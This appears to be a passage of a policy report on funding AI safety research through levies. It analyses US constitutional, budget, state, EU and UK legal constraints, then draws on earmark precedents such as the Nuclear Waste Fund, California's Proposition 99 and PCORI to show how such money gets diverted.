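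### Making developers pay for speech they dislike

A safety fund might pay for a paper concluding that a developer's model deceives its users. The developer could then argue that the levy violates the First Amendment by forcing it to pay for someone else's speech.

In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom company objected to a compulsory charge of up to a cent a pound, nearly all of which paid for generic advertising, because it wanted to tell customers that its mushrooms were better than other producers'. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, 6 to 3, because the charge existed mainly to fund speech and was not part of a wider program of regulation. Four years later, in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association*, the Court upheld a charge of $1 a head on cattle that paid for the "Beef. It's What's for Dinner" advertising campaign. The Department of Agriculture controlled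 that campaign, so the Court treated it as the government's own speech, which taxpayers routinely fund even when some of them dislike it.

The legally safest design under these cases would be a federal agency that sets the research program and approves what the fund publishes. But an agency that approves findings can also suppress them, which would be a poor way to run a science program. Congress could instead leave conclusions to the researchers and rely on *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), in which the Court let a public university charge students a compulsory fee for student groups because it distributed the money without favoring any viewpoint. Grants awarded on scientific merit would fit that reasoning fairly well. The mushroom case also applies less directly to a research levy, because it concerned advertising rather than research such as measuring how often a model lies. The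 compelled-speech argument would be strongest against a private body that collected the levy and ran publicity campaigns about the dangers of AI.

### Taking shares

An equity tax is easier to challenge than a cash levy under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Ordinary taxes do not count as takings, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, even though the program was meant to support raisin prices. A developer could argue that requiring it to hand over shares is also a taking. The government could answer that the company issues new shares and the owners keep all their old ones, just as if the company had sold shares to pay a cash tax. Letting the company pay the same value in cash would strengthen that answer, because the shares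 would then be only a means of payment.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. If a state had 2 percent of the country's people and no AI companies, its residents would still have to supply 2 percent of the revenue, so a direct tax on AI companies is unworkable. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, and taxes on an activity, known as excises, do not count as direct. A charge on AI sales is plainly an excise, but a charge equal to a fraction of a company's total value looks more like a property tax, which is direct.

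In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans' shares of undistributed foreign profits, but the majority declined to say whether Congress can tax a gain before anyone receives it. Four justices indicated that it can't. Supporters of an equity tax would call it an excise on the privilege of running an AI business as a corporation, relying on a 1911 decision that upheld a tax of that kind measured by income. That argument is plausible for a 1 percent levy, but at the 50 percent in Senator Sanders's bill, a court would have more reason to treat the levy as a transfer of the company than as a tax on its activity. A fund that depended on the shares might have to wait years for a ruling.

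### The charge on chip sales to China

President Trump has already tried to take a share of AI revenue without a new statute. In August 2025 he offered to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips in China in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, Fortune (2025) reported. In December Trump announced the same approach for the more powerful H200, at 25 percent.

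The following month the government put the H200 plan into legal form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider license applications for such chips case by case. The next day Trump imposed the 25 percent as an import tariff. The H200s come from Taiwan, and the plan requires them to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can tax them as imports.

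Dong, a lawyer at a nonprofit that litigates over technology risks, considers the charge illegal on three grounds. The Export Control Reform Act bans any fee in connection with an export license application. The tariff law that Trump used allows him to adjust imports that threaten national security, yet the tariff exempts almost every chip that stays in the country. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. The last argument is stronger for the H200 than for the H20, which could go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States.

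Nvidia has little reason to sue over a payment that reopens a large market. Dong argues that others could sue, including rival chipmakers, American customers who face higher prices, and states such as California that lose tax revenue when the payment cuts Nvidia's profit. No court appears to have ruled on the charge. None of the proceeds are earmarked for safety research, and the charge may have raised very little. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that the first license, in February, was subject to the 25 percent duty. In mid-May, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy but that no chips had shipped.

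An act of Congress would remove the first two objections but not the third. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court struck down a per-barrel charge on exported crude oil, even though Congress had created the charge and earmarked it for oil spills. The judges considered whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it matched a service to the exporter. A safety levy on exported chips would fail in the same way. A levy on computing used for training carries little risk because it applies before anything leaves the country. A levy on AI services sold to foreign customers is less certain. The Export Clause covers "Articles", which suggests goods, but courts have not settled how it applies to software. The law could exempt those sales or require the agency to refund the levy on them if a court ordered it.

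### Passing a levy with a simple majority

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Budget reconciliation lets certain tax and spending bills pass with a simple majority, which Faivre and Cen consider an important advantage of taxes over other kinds of AI regulation.

The advantage applies more to the tax than to the research. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal revenue or spending, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. If the presiding officer agrees, normally on the advice of the Senate's parliamentarian, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage broke the rule, although budget officials expected the wage increase to add tens of billions of dollars to the deficit.

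| Provision | Likely result under the Byrd rule |
|---|---|
| A 1 percent tax on AI revenue | Stays, because it raises money |
| Automatic payments from a fund for research grants | Stays if the right committee writes it |
| A label reserving the money for a later Congress to spend | At risk, because it changes no spending by itself |
| A duty to publish findings or keep the grant board independent | At risk, because any budget effect is incidental |
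| A minimum safety compute share | Drops out, because it is regulation |

An earmark can survive reconciliation when it actually moves money. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which Congress passed that way, revived an oil tax that goes to the Superfund for cleaning up toxic waste. The drafters of a safety levy would also have to account for committee jurisdictions. The Senate Finance Committee writes taxes, while the Commerce Committee oversees the main federal agency that tests AI models. If the year's budget plan instructs only the Finance Committee, senators could object to a research program in that committee's part of the bill.

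The Senate parliamentarian sometimes allows regulation that is written as a condition on money. In 2025, Senate Republicans rewrote a ban on state AI regulation as a condition on federal broadband funds. The parliamentarian allowed it, though the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of a safety compute share could try something similar by taxing all of a developer's computing and giving a credit for the part used for safety research. The credit would change revenue, but the parliamentarian might still conclude that revenue was not its purpose.

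Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). They could then pass a reconciliation bill without Republican votes, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Until 2029, a federal levy therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

### What a state can charge

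States have begun to tax AI's inputs. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. The state's authority is clear because a data center draws its power in one place. Authority to tax AI sales or training is less clear. Many of Ramzanali's 34 options are for states, though Ramzanali notes that some of the necessary powers are contested.

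The Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law, bars states from taxing internet access or placing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A tax discriminates if it falls on an online transaction but not on a similar one offline. If a state taxed an AI service that drafts contracts but not lawyers who do the same work, the developer would argue that the two services are similar and the state would disagree. It is unclear which side would win. Opponents of Maryland's 2021 tax on digital advertising have raised the same objection, because the state does not tax billboards. A broad sales tax on both human and automated services would avoid the problem, but it would no longer be a levy on AI. A charge on the computing used for training would be safer, because training a model is not a sale. The act also excludes fees for a specific service or privilege from its definition of a tax, which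 helps an assessment like New York's.

The Constitution also limits how far a state can burden commerce with other states. Under *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), a state tax must fall on a business with a real connection to the state, cover only a fair share of its activity, treat out-of-state businesses equally and bear a fair relation to what the state provides. A developer with many customers in New York has enough of a connection even without an office there. But if it earns $50 billion in total and $4 billion from New Yorkers, a 1 percent levy should raise $40 million, not the $500 million that 1 percent of its total revenue would yield. Courts test such formulas by imagining that every state adopted the same one, and fifty states that each took 1 percent of total revenue would together take half of it.

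How a state spends the money can also make the charge unlawful. In *West Lynn Creamery v. Healy* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts charge on all milk sold in the state because the proceeds went only to Massachusetts dairy farmers, who competed with the outsiders paying it. Grants to local universities would be less vulnerable, since universities do not compete with AI developers for customers. Refunding the charge only to developers based in the state would plainly be unlawful.

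Since 1978, California's constitution has required two-thirds of each house to approve a tax increase, which means 54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators. The legislature could once avoid this requirement by charging a fee to companies that caused a harm. In 1997 the state supreme court upheld a fee that made lead paint makers pay for screening and treating children. A safety research levy on AI developers would have fitted that decision well. But in 2010 voters passed Proposition 26, which turned most such charges into taxes. The exceptions include charges that cover the reasonable cost of inspections, audits and licenses, so a simple majority of the legislature could still make developers pay for oversight. A charge to fund research grants would probably need a two-thirds vote or a ballot measure, which voters can pass by a simple majority.

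### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI laws, but the Trump administration has tried to override them without one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and that cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already displaces conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

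The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. The courts have not settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any judge ruled. The untested legal threat may have been enough to make Colorado weaken its law.

The bills in Congress matter more, because a statute can clearly override state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that Obernolte and Trahan released a broad discussion draft in June with a three-year limit on state rules. Their narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding outside audits, incident reports, and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the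 Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

A plain state tax on AI revenue would probably survive the bill, because it would not require disclosure, audits or reporting. New York's assessment is more vulnerable. It funds an office that mostly handles those duties, so if Congress preempted them, the office would have few costs left to recover. The bill's section on audits also covers some requirements to register before developing or releasing a model, and New York makes payment part of registration. The bill lists state powers that it preserves, including laws that do not target AI developers, protections for children and the state's own purchases of AI, but the list does not include taxes or fees. Adding a sentence that preserves state taxes and fees would remove most of the doubt.

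The wording is already changing. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), two House committees received the bill in July. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026) reported the same month, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that negotiators were split over how far to go. A state that wants a levy now should put it in the tax code, separate from its AI safety rules, so that a federal law overriding those rules does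 not also override the levy.

### Europe's two routes

All 27 European Union countries must agree to an EU tax, whereas most market rules, including the AI Act, can pass with the support of 15 countries that represent 65 percent of the population. In 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3 percent tax on large digital companies' revenue, but Ireland, Sweden and Denmark were among the countries that blocked it. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, including AI developers, and would have similar reasons to oppose an AI tax.

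A supervisory fee avoids the veto. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 percent of each company's worldwide profit. Because the cap depends on profit, a platform that loses money pays nothing, and the same rule would exempt several of the largest AI developers. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had calculated their fees. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but the court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the mistake.

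The AI Act has no such fee for developers of general-purpose models. The EU could add one through its ordinary legislative procedure, and the fee could reasonably cover the cost of developing tests that regulators need. A fee that funded a large program of research grants would look like a tax, and any government that opposed it could challenge it in court on that ground. Individual countries can still tax AI sales, as France does with digital services.

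Britain has fewer legal obstacles. Parliament can create a levy for any purpose with an ordinary majority, and it has often given ministers the power to set the details. Under a 1947 act, ministers charged industries such as iron casting, lace and cutlery for scientific research that served the whole industry. An AI levy would be legally safer under its own act, because the 1947 act was written for a manufacturing economy.

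More recently, the Gambling Act of 2005 let ministers impose a levy on gambling companies, but governments relied on voluntary contributions for nearly two decades. The compulsory levy began only in April 2025, at 0.1 to 1.1 percent of what companies keep after paying out winnings, and research is one of its purposes. The legal power alone raised no money, although ministers could use it to threaten the industry.

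### Retaliation from Washington

Almost all the companies above a high revenue threshold would be American, so a European levy would invite the same US trade threats that digital services taxes have. After France adopted a 3 percent tax in 2019, the US government proposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne and cheese. It later chose a 25 percent tariff on a shorter list of goods, but suspended the tariff before it took effect. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against any country that kept a digital tax. The threat to limit chip exports would be especially awkward for a government trying to build its own AI industry.

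Retaliation is a serious problem for a small levy because it could cost far more than the levy raises. If AI developers sold $3 billion of services in Britain, a 1 percent levy would raise $30 million for research. A retaliatory 25 percent tariff on $1 billion of British goods would cost exporters and their customers up to $250 million. A finance minister would not accept that risk to fund a research grant program.

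A fee tied to the cost of supervision is easier to defend than a tax on revenue, because the United States charges its own companies such fees. But the US government has objected to European digital rules as well as taxes. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative listed European companies that could face fees or restrictions in response, including the French AI developer Mistral. The US objection would be much weaker if Congress also adopted a research levy and both sides let developers deduct what they had paid the other.

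### Polls, companies and a tobacco tax

American voters like the idea of taxing AI companies. Ramzanali cites a poll from October 2026 in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. In another, from June, 69 percent of working-class voters favored taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to support workers. Campaign groups published both polls, and the second question's wording encourages agreement by contrasting corporations that replace workers with aid for workers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government has done too little to regulate AI. That is encouraging for a tax that needs votes from both parties, although the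 finding concerns regulation rather than taxation.

None of these questions was about safety research. Voters who want money for displaced workers might be unenthusiastic about grants to computer scientists, or they might prefer those grants to another federal jobs program. A pollster could find out cheaply by asking about the same 1 percent levy with different uses for the money.

Some AI companies accept taxes in principle, at least when the purpose is to share the gains from AI. Anthropic and Amodei have made proposals, and Faivre and Cen report that a recent OpenAI policy paper revived Altman's idea of an American Equity Fund, which would distribute returns from owning AI capital. These proposals are meant for a richer future, and some would cost the companies little until then. Technology groups have fought much smaller burdens that apply now, such as those in the RAISE Act. A developer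 that already pays for a large safety team has the least reason to object to a research levy, since its rivals would have to pay too.

Californians voted on a similar proposal in June 2012. Proposition 29 would have added $1 to the tax on a pack of cigarettes, mainly to pay for research on cancer and other smoking-related diseases. The state's budget analyst expected it to raise about $855 million in the first year, including roughly $468 million for research grants. The analyst expected total revenue to fall by about 3 percent a year after that as people smoked less. The American Cancer Society and the cyclist Lance Armstrong supported it.

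In March, about two-thirds of likely voters told pollsters they favored the measure. Tobacco companies then spent more than $40 million on the campaign against it. Their advertisements mostly attacked the spending plan rather than defending smoking, warning of a new bureaucracy and pointing out that the research money could leave California. The measure lost by 24,076 votes out of 5.2 million, with 49.8 percent in favor.

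Four years later Californians approved a $2 increase, Proposition 56, with 64 percent of the vote. Most of that money went to health care for people on low incomes, and research got a small share. The change of purpose may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because the later vote took place in a presidential election with a much larger turnout. AI developers could afford a campaign many times the size of the tobacco companies'. They could attack a safety levy on the same grounds, because good research may well happen in another state or country, so the levy's supporters would need an answer before the advertisements started.

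## Keeping the money from being diverted

Even if a law reserves a levy for safety research, a later legislature can still spend the money on something else. It can abolish the research fund and keep the tax. It can keep the fund but release almost none of the money. Or it can let the fund pay out in full while cutting researchers' funding from general taxation, so that their total funding hardly changes.

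### Britain's Aggregates Levy

Britain has taxed the extraction of rock, sand and gravel since April 2002, initially at £1.60 a tonne. The government wanted builders to pay for some of the environmental damage from quarrying and to use more recycled material. It allocated up to a tenth of the revenue to the Aggregates Levy Sustainability Fund, which spent about £20 million a year in England. Part of the money paid for research, according to *Aggregates levy*, a page by BMAPA, the trade body for companies that dredge sand and gravel from the seabed.

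The government closed the fund in March 2011 but kept the levy. In the next financial year the levy raised £290 million, slightly more than in the fund's last year. Over the following decade it raised about £3.4 billion, a tenth of which would have been £344 million. The rate has since risen to £2.16 a tonne.

This kind of diversion is easy to miss because receipts and spending usually appear in different documents. HMRC, the tax authority, reports the levy's receipts in its *Environmental Taxes Bulletin* (2026). A reader who followed only those figures would have seen nothing unusual in 2011, because the change was in the environment department's budget.

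The fund could have been much harder to close if the law had included a clause ending the levy automatically whenever the fund ended. Ministers who wanted to save £20 million a year would then have had to give up £290 million in levy revenue.

### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Under a 1982 law, American nuclear power companies paid the federal government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to dispose of their waste. The fee raised about $750 million a year, according to Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund*. The government was supposed to open a permanent repository by 1998. It chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site but has never opened a repository.

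The money is still there, at least on paper. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives these figures:

| | 1983 to 2025 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from nuclear power companies | $21.8 billion | $8 million |
| Interest and other investment income | $37.3 billion | $1,947 million |
| Federal payments, mostly for defense waste | $3.8 billion | $8 million |
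| Total income | $62.9 billion | $1,963 million |
| Spending | $11.5 billion | $22 million |
| Balance at the end of the period | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion |

At the 2025 rate of spending, the balance would last more than 2,300 years even without further interest. In a research fund, the concern is the money not yet promised to grants.

Congress has to release the money each year and releases very little. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows $12.04 million for each of 2025 and 2026, and a request for the same amount in 2027. Federal budget rules gave Congress a reason to hold back. The fee reduced the deficit automatically, but spending from the fund counted against the limits on annual appropriations, so every dollar spent on the repository left one less for other programs. The fund holds its balance in government bonds, so the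 government has borrowed the cash and used it elsewhere.

The power companies eventually got the fee stopped. The 1982 law requires the energy secretary to check every year whether the fee matches the cost of disposal. After the Obama administration abandoned Yucca Mountain, the secretary had no planned site on which to base a cost estimate. He told the court that the fund might end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion over. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Department of Energy* (2013), a federal appeals court called that range "absolutely useless" and ordered him to propose a fee of zero. The Department of Energy did so in January 2014, and collection stopped that May.

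The ruling did not give the companies a refund or free them from eventually paying for disposal. The government can charge the fee again if it revives Yucca Mountain or Congress adopts another plan. In the meantime, because the government broke its promise to collect the waste, taxpayers compensate the companies for storing it at their plants.

A yearly check of this kind would let AI developers challenge a levy whose revenue was piling up unspent, but a successful challenge would end the levy, not release the money to researchers. The wording of the check also matters, because an official can match a levy to an approved research budget but not to the cost of making AI safe.

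### California's Proposition 99

In the third kind of diversion, the legislature cuts its existing spending on safety research once the levy comes in, which may not show up in the fund's own accounts. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on safety research from general taxation, and a new levy adds $300 million. If the legislature then withdraws its $100 million, researchers get $300 million instead of $400 million, even though every dollar of the levy has gone to research. To detect this, an auditor has to compare all public spending on safety research before and after the levy, then guess what the legislature would have spent without it. The economists William Evans and Ping Zhang studied American states that reserve lottery profits for schools, and found that each reserved dollar raised school spending by less than a dollar.

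California did something cruder with its tobacco tax. It spent research money on medical programs that it would otherwise have had to cut or fund from general taxes. In 1988 voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes. It reserved 20 percent of the revenue for anti-smoking education and 5 percent for research on tobacco-related disease. The research share came to 1.25 cents a pack, according to TRDRP, the University of California program that awards the grants. The state could spend up to 70 percent on medical care for poor people, whether or not tobacco had made them ill.

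The tax had no end date, but the legislature still had to pass a law every few years to spend the money. *Shifting Allegiances* (Monardi, Balbach and colleagues, 1996) reports that research received its full 5 percent of spending until 1991, 4.5 percent for the next three years and 0.9 percent after that. By mid-1996 the state had diverted $59 million of the $195 million that voters had reserved for research. *Undermining Popular Government* (Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues, 1995) reports that the law for 1994–95 gave the research program $3.7 million and moved $11 million from the research account to a program that insured pregnant women and infants.

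Both reports came from a university team with a stake in the outcome. The research account had paid for the team's earlier study of tobacco companies' campaign contributions. That study angered Willie Brown, the speaker of the state Assembly, who demanded that the university stop the work. The university refused. The California Medical Association then attacked the research program as a waste of money that should go to medical care. Governor Pete Wilson vetoed a bill to extend the program, although the legislature had passed it unanimously. However, the state conceded in court that it had spent the money on medical services, so the central claim does not depend on the team's word.

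Health groups had accepted smaller diversions from the education account for years, but in 1994 they sued. The state argued that a medical screening program for children counted as tobacco education because its forms included three questions about smoking. Four-fifths of the screenings were of children under six. Judge Roger Warren replied that "one can't make a cat into a dog by calling it Fido" and ruled that the state had illegally diverted $128 million from the education and research accounts.

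Judge Warren could forbid the state to misuse the money but could not order it to fund research, so the research account was on course to hold $58.7 million unspent by June 1996. The Nuclear Waste Fund has the same problem on a larger scale. The California legislature also tried to change the percentages to give research 1 percent, but a second judge blocked the change.

In *American Lung Assn. v. Wilson* (1996), the California Court of Appeal rejected the state's appeal on a narrow ground. California's constitution requires the legislature to restate a section of law as amended, and legislators had changed where the money went without changing the text of the section that set the shares. The court did not decide whether they could have cut the research share openly.

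By then, according to *Holding Government Accountable*, the legislature and governor had already restored the full 5 percent for research. They did so in 1996, after an aggressive public campaign by health groups. The lawsuits had stopped the spending on medical services, but it took political pressure to restart the grants.

### The fee that funds PCORI

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) pays for studies that compare medical treatments, such as surgery and physical therapy for the same back problem. Like AI safety research, these studies are a public good that no single company has much reason to fund. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the institute and a fee on health insurers and on employers that insure their own workers.

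The fee is a fixed sum per insured person. The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *IRS Adjusts PCORI Fee* (2025) gives the rate as $3.84 for plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, up from $3.47. At $3.84, a plan with 10,000 members owes $38,400, and if the fee applies to 160 million people, it raises about $614 million a year. The rate rises each year with national health spending, so the legislature does not have to vote for each increase. Companies pay the fee once a year with an ordinary tax return.

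Money from the fee goes into a trust fund. About four-fifths of it goes to PCORI, a nonprofit corporation outside the government, and the rest to the health department for related work. Neither needs a new vote of Congress to receive its share. Congress also adds money from general taxation on a schedule it set years in advance, rising from about $275 million in 2020 to about $400 million in 2029. That schedule makes it harder to withdraw general funding quietly as the fee brings in more.

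The fee lapsed once, for less than three months. It was due to expire on September 30, 2019, according to EY's *New amount for PCORI fee calculation increases to $3.84 per covered life* (2025), and Congress did not extend it in time. On December 20 of that year, the president signed a spending law that extended the fee for ten years, through 2029, according to the IRS's *10-Year extension of Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee*.

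PCORI is only one case, and its success may not be due only to good design. A fee of $3.84 is hard to notice in a premium of several thousand dollars, and thousands of insurers and employers share the cost. A safety levy would fall mostly on a few companies that would notice every payment and could afford to lobby against each renewal.

### Comparing the protections

| Earmark | How the money is released | End date | Result |
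|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregates Levy fund | Through the government's normal budget | None for the tax | Fund closed in 2011, tax continues |
| Nuclear Waste Fund | By a yearly vote of Congress | None for the fee | $51.4 billion unspent |
| Proposition 99 research account | By a new state law every few years | None for the tax | Research cut to 0.9 percent, then restored |
| PCORI trust fund | Automatically | Ten years at a time | Renewed after a short lapse |

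Automatic release looks like the most valuable protection, because opponents would have to pass a law to stop the money rather than just block a yearly appropriation. California used this approach when it raised its tobacco tax again in 2016. Under section 30130.53 of the California Legislature's *Revenue and Taxation Code*, the revenue is "continuously appropriated" for its stated purposes, and the state may not transfer or lend it to other funds. Under Proposition 99, by contrast, section 30125 of the same code lets the state borrow the money for its general budget and repay it with interest. This protects the total but could still leave a laboratory unpaid for a year.

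The drawback of automatic release is that a fund can keep paying for poor work. The 2016 measure partly addresses this by requiring every recipient to account for the money each year, as the California State Auditor explains. These accounts show where the money went, but not whether the research was good.

Paying the money to a body outside the treasury gives it only limited protection. In 1998 California voters created a tobacco tax for young children's programs and gave most of the money to county commissions. When the state tried to take $1 billion from the commissions in 2011, they sued, and a judge held that the state needed voters' approval to take it, according to California Healthline's *Judge*. Ohio had put some of its tobacco settlement money into a separate foundation. In 2008 legislators took that money for an economic stimulus package, then used it for health programs unrelated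 to smoking, and closed the foundation. CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Fund Move OK* reports that the state's supreme court allowed this.

The Ohio foundation's trustees had also sued, but the county commissions had an advantage because legislators alone could not change an earmark that voters had created. Even voters' earmarks are not always safe, though. In July 2026 a judge tentatively upheld cuts to programs that California voters had funded with a cannabis tax, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Judge tentatively finds California cannabis tax revenue changes constitutional* (2026).

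Voters cannot pass federal laws by initiative, and one Congress cannot stop the next from repealing a law. A federal safety fund would therefore be best protected by holding little uncommitted money. If it held $600 million and had signed grants for $550 million of it, only the remaining $50 million would be easy for legislators to take. Ohio's foundation tried to transfer some of its money to a national anti-smoking group, but only after legislators had voted to take it.

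A supermajority rule also did little to protect research money in California. The legislature could change Proposition 99 only with a four-fifths vote in each house, but the 1994 diversion passed by 72 votes to 3 in the Assembly and 32 to 6 in the Senate. Legislators of both parties preferred medical care for children to research grants. In a poll taken while the tax was being drafted, however, 60 percent of voters supported spending on research, compared with 42 percent who supported more money for the state's medical program for the poor.

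A floor under existing funding is meant to keep legislators from replacing that funding with levy money. Proposition 99 requires that its money "supplement existing levels of service", but wording that general leaves much open to dispute. A dollar figure is clearer. Congress could provide that developers owe the levy only in years when it also gives its AI testing center at least $10 million from general taxation, the center's current maximum. Congress would then lose far more in levy revenue than it saved by cutting the center's funding. The figure should rise with inflation so that the floor keeps its real value. Developers would also have a reason to lobby for cuts to the center, since falling one dollar short of the floor would cancel the levy. Reducing the levy in proportion to the cut would weaken that incentive.

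Refunds of unspent money, like those New York once required from its energy research assessment, give payers a reason to watch the balance. They would have made the Nuclear Waste Fund very hard to sustain. But payers can also gain from delay. If a fund failed to award $200 million and five developers shared the refund equally, each would get $40 million back, so none of them should have a say in how fast grants go out. Refunds also give researchers nothing, so they protect payers better than they protect the levy's purpose.

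An expiry date can help protect the money if it covers both the tax and the spending, but it can hurt if it covers only the spending. California's tax was permanent while its spending laws were short, and Aguinaga and colleagues observe that each renewal gave opponents another chance to divert the money. For PCORI, the tax and the spending run for the same ten years, so legislators who want the revenue must renew the research too, and grantees can plan for most of a decade. AI revenue changes so fast that ten years may be too long to leave a safety levy's rate untouched, but a legislature could review the rate every two years without reopening the question of what the money is for.

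### The Treasury's objection

Finance ministries tend to dislike even well-drafted earmarks. They argue that a government should pool its taxes and compare every use of the money, because the revenue from a particular tax rarely matches what a particular program needs.

Tobacco taxes show that revenue from an earmarked tax can fall even when the need it funds does not. TRDRP (2026) reports that its tobacco tax revenue has fallen by half in six years and will keep falling, although people who smoked decades ago are still developing cancer. The Columbian's *Programs at risk as taxes from smokers drop* reports that California's tobacco tax for young children's programs raised about $690 million in 1999 but $388 million in 2021–22, even with added revenue from a new tax on vaping.

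A safety levy's revenue might triple in a year without any increase in the number of good research proposals, and officials would feel pressure to spend it anyway. The revenue could also collapse in a price war just as more dangerous models arrived.

From 1920 Britain reserved its vehicle taxes for a Road Fund, which ran a surplus every year. Winston Churchill, then finance minister, took part of the money for general spending in 1926. He also objected to the earmark because he feared that motorists would come to claim "the moral ownership of the roads" they had paid for. Parliament ended the earmark in 1936 but kept the tax, which many British drivers still call road tax. AI developers might similarly claim moral ownership of the research they fund.

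An earmark doesn't have to spend exactly what the tax brings in, and the mismatch between revenue and need is a strong reason for it not to. A legislature could approve a research budget of $300 million a year for five years and put any extra revenue into a reserve of up to $300 million. Once the reserve was full, the levy rate would fall. If revenue then dropped to $150 million a year, the reserve would cover the shortfall for two years, long enough to raise the rate or wind down some grants. The legislature would have to write the limit on the reserve into the law, or the reserve could keep growing, as the Nuclear Waste Fund did.

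Ordinary budgeting does not reliably match money to need either. American states will collect $21.7 billion from tobacco taxes and legal settlements in fiscal year 2026 and spend 3.4 percent of it, about $740 million, on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), which lobbies for more such spending. Even if the states weighed their options and preferred schools and hospitals, legislators have a particular reason to undervalue safety research, because most of the people it protects live elsewhere or have not been born.

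How much flexibility a government loses also depends on the size of the earmark. Earmarking a fifth of all taxes would leave it little room to respond to a recession, whereas the model levy would tie up about 0.02 percent of federal revenue. A finance ministry would find it harder to decide how to answer the next hundred groups that asked for a small earmark. It could reasonably limit earmarks to cases where the payers both cause the problem and use what the money buys. A safety levy would meet that test, and most of the others would not.

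## Deciding who spends the money and on what

A developer that pays for safety research will usually prefer some findings to others. It might welcome a study of how criminals misuse chatbots and dislike one concluding that its own training methods teach models to deceive. The people who choose which studies to fund can come under pressure from the companies that pay, the researchers who apply and the government that appoints them.

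### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, Britain's gambling regulator required licensed companies to give money every year to organizations working on gambling harm, but the companies chose how much to give. Much of the money went through GambleAware, a charity that depended on the industry for income. Bowden-Jones, Hook and colleagues reported in *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* (2022) that many universities, researchers and clinicians could not accept funding by this route, partly because of perceived conflicts of interest. They proposed a 1 percent levy and wanted a body with no ties to the industry, such as the Medical Research Council, to distribute the research money.

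The compulsory levy that replaced voluntary giving in April 2025 follows that plan fairly closely. The rates in the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, depend on the type of business. If each keeps £100 million after paying out winnings, an online company owes £1.1 million, a casino £500,000 and a bingo hall £200,000. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research.

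UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes the Medical Research Council, distributes most of the research money. The research share is £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. The first awards paid for an evidence center led by four universities, 19 research partnerships, 32 rapid reviews of existing studies and four policy fellowships. The Gambling Commission, the regulator, has £2.8 million of levy money for its own research in 2026–27.

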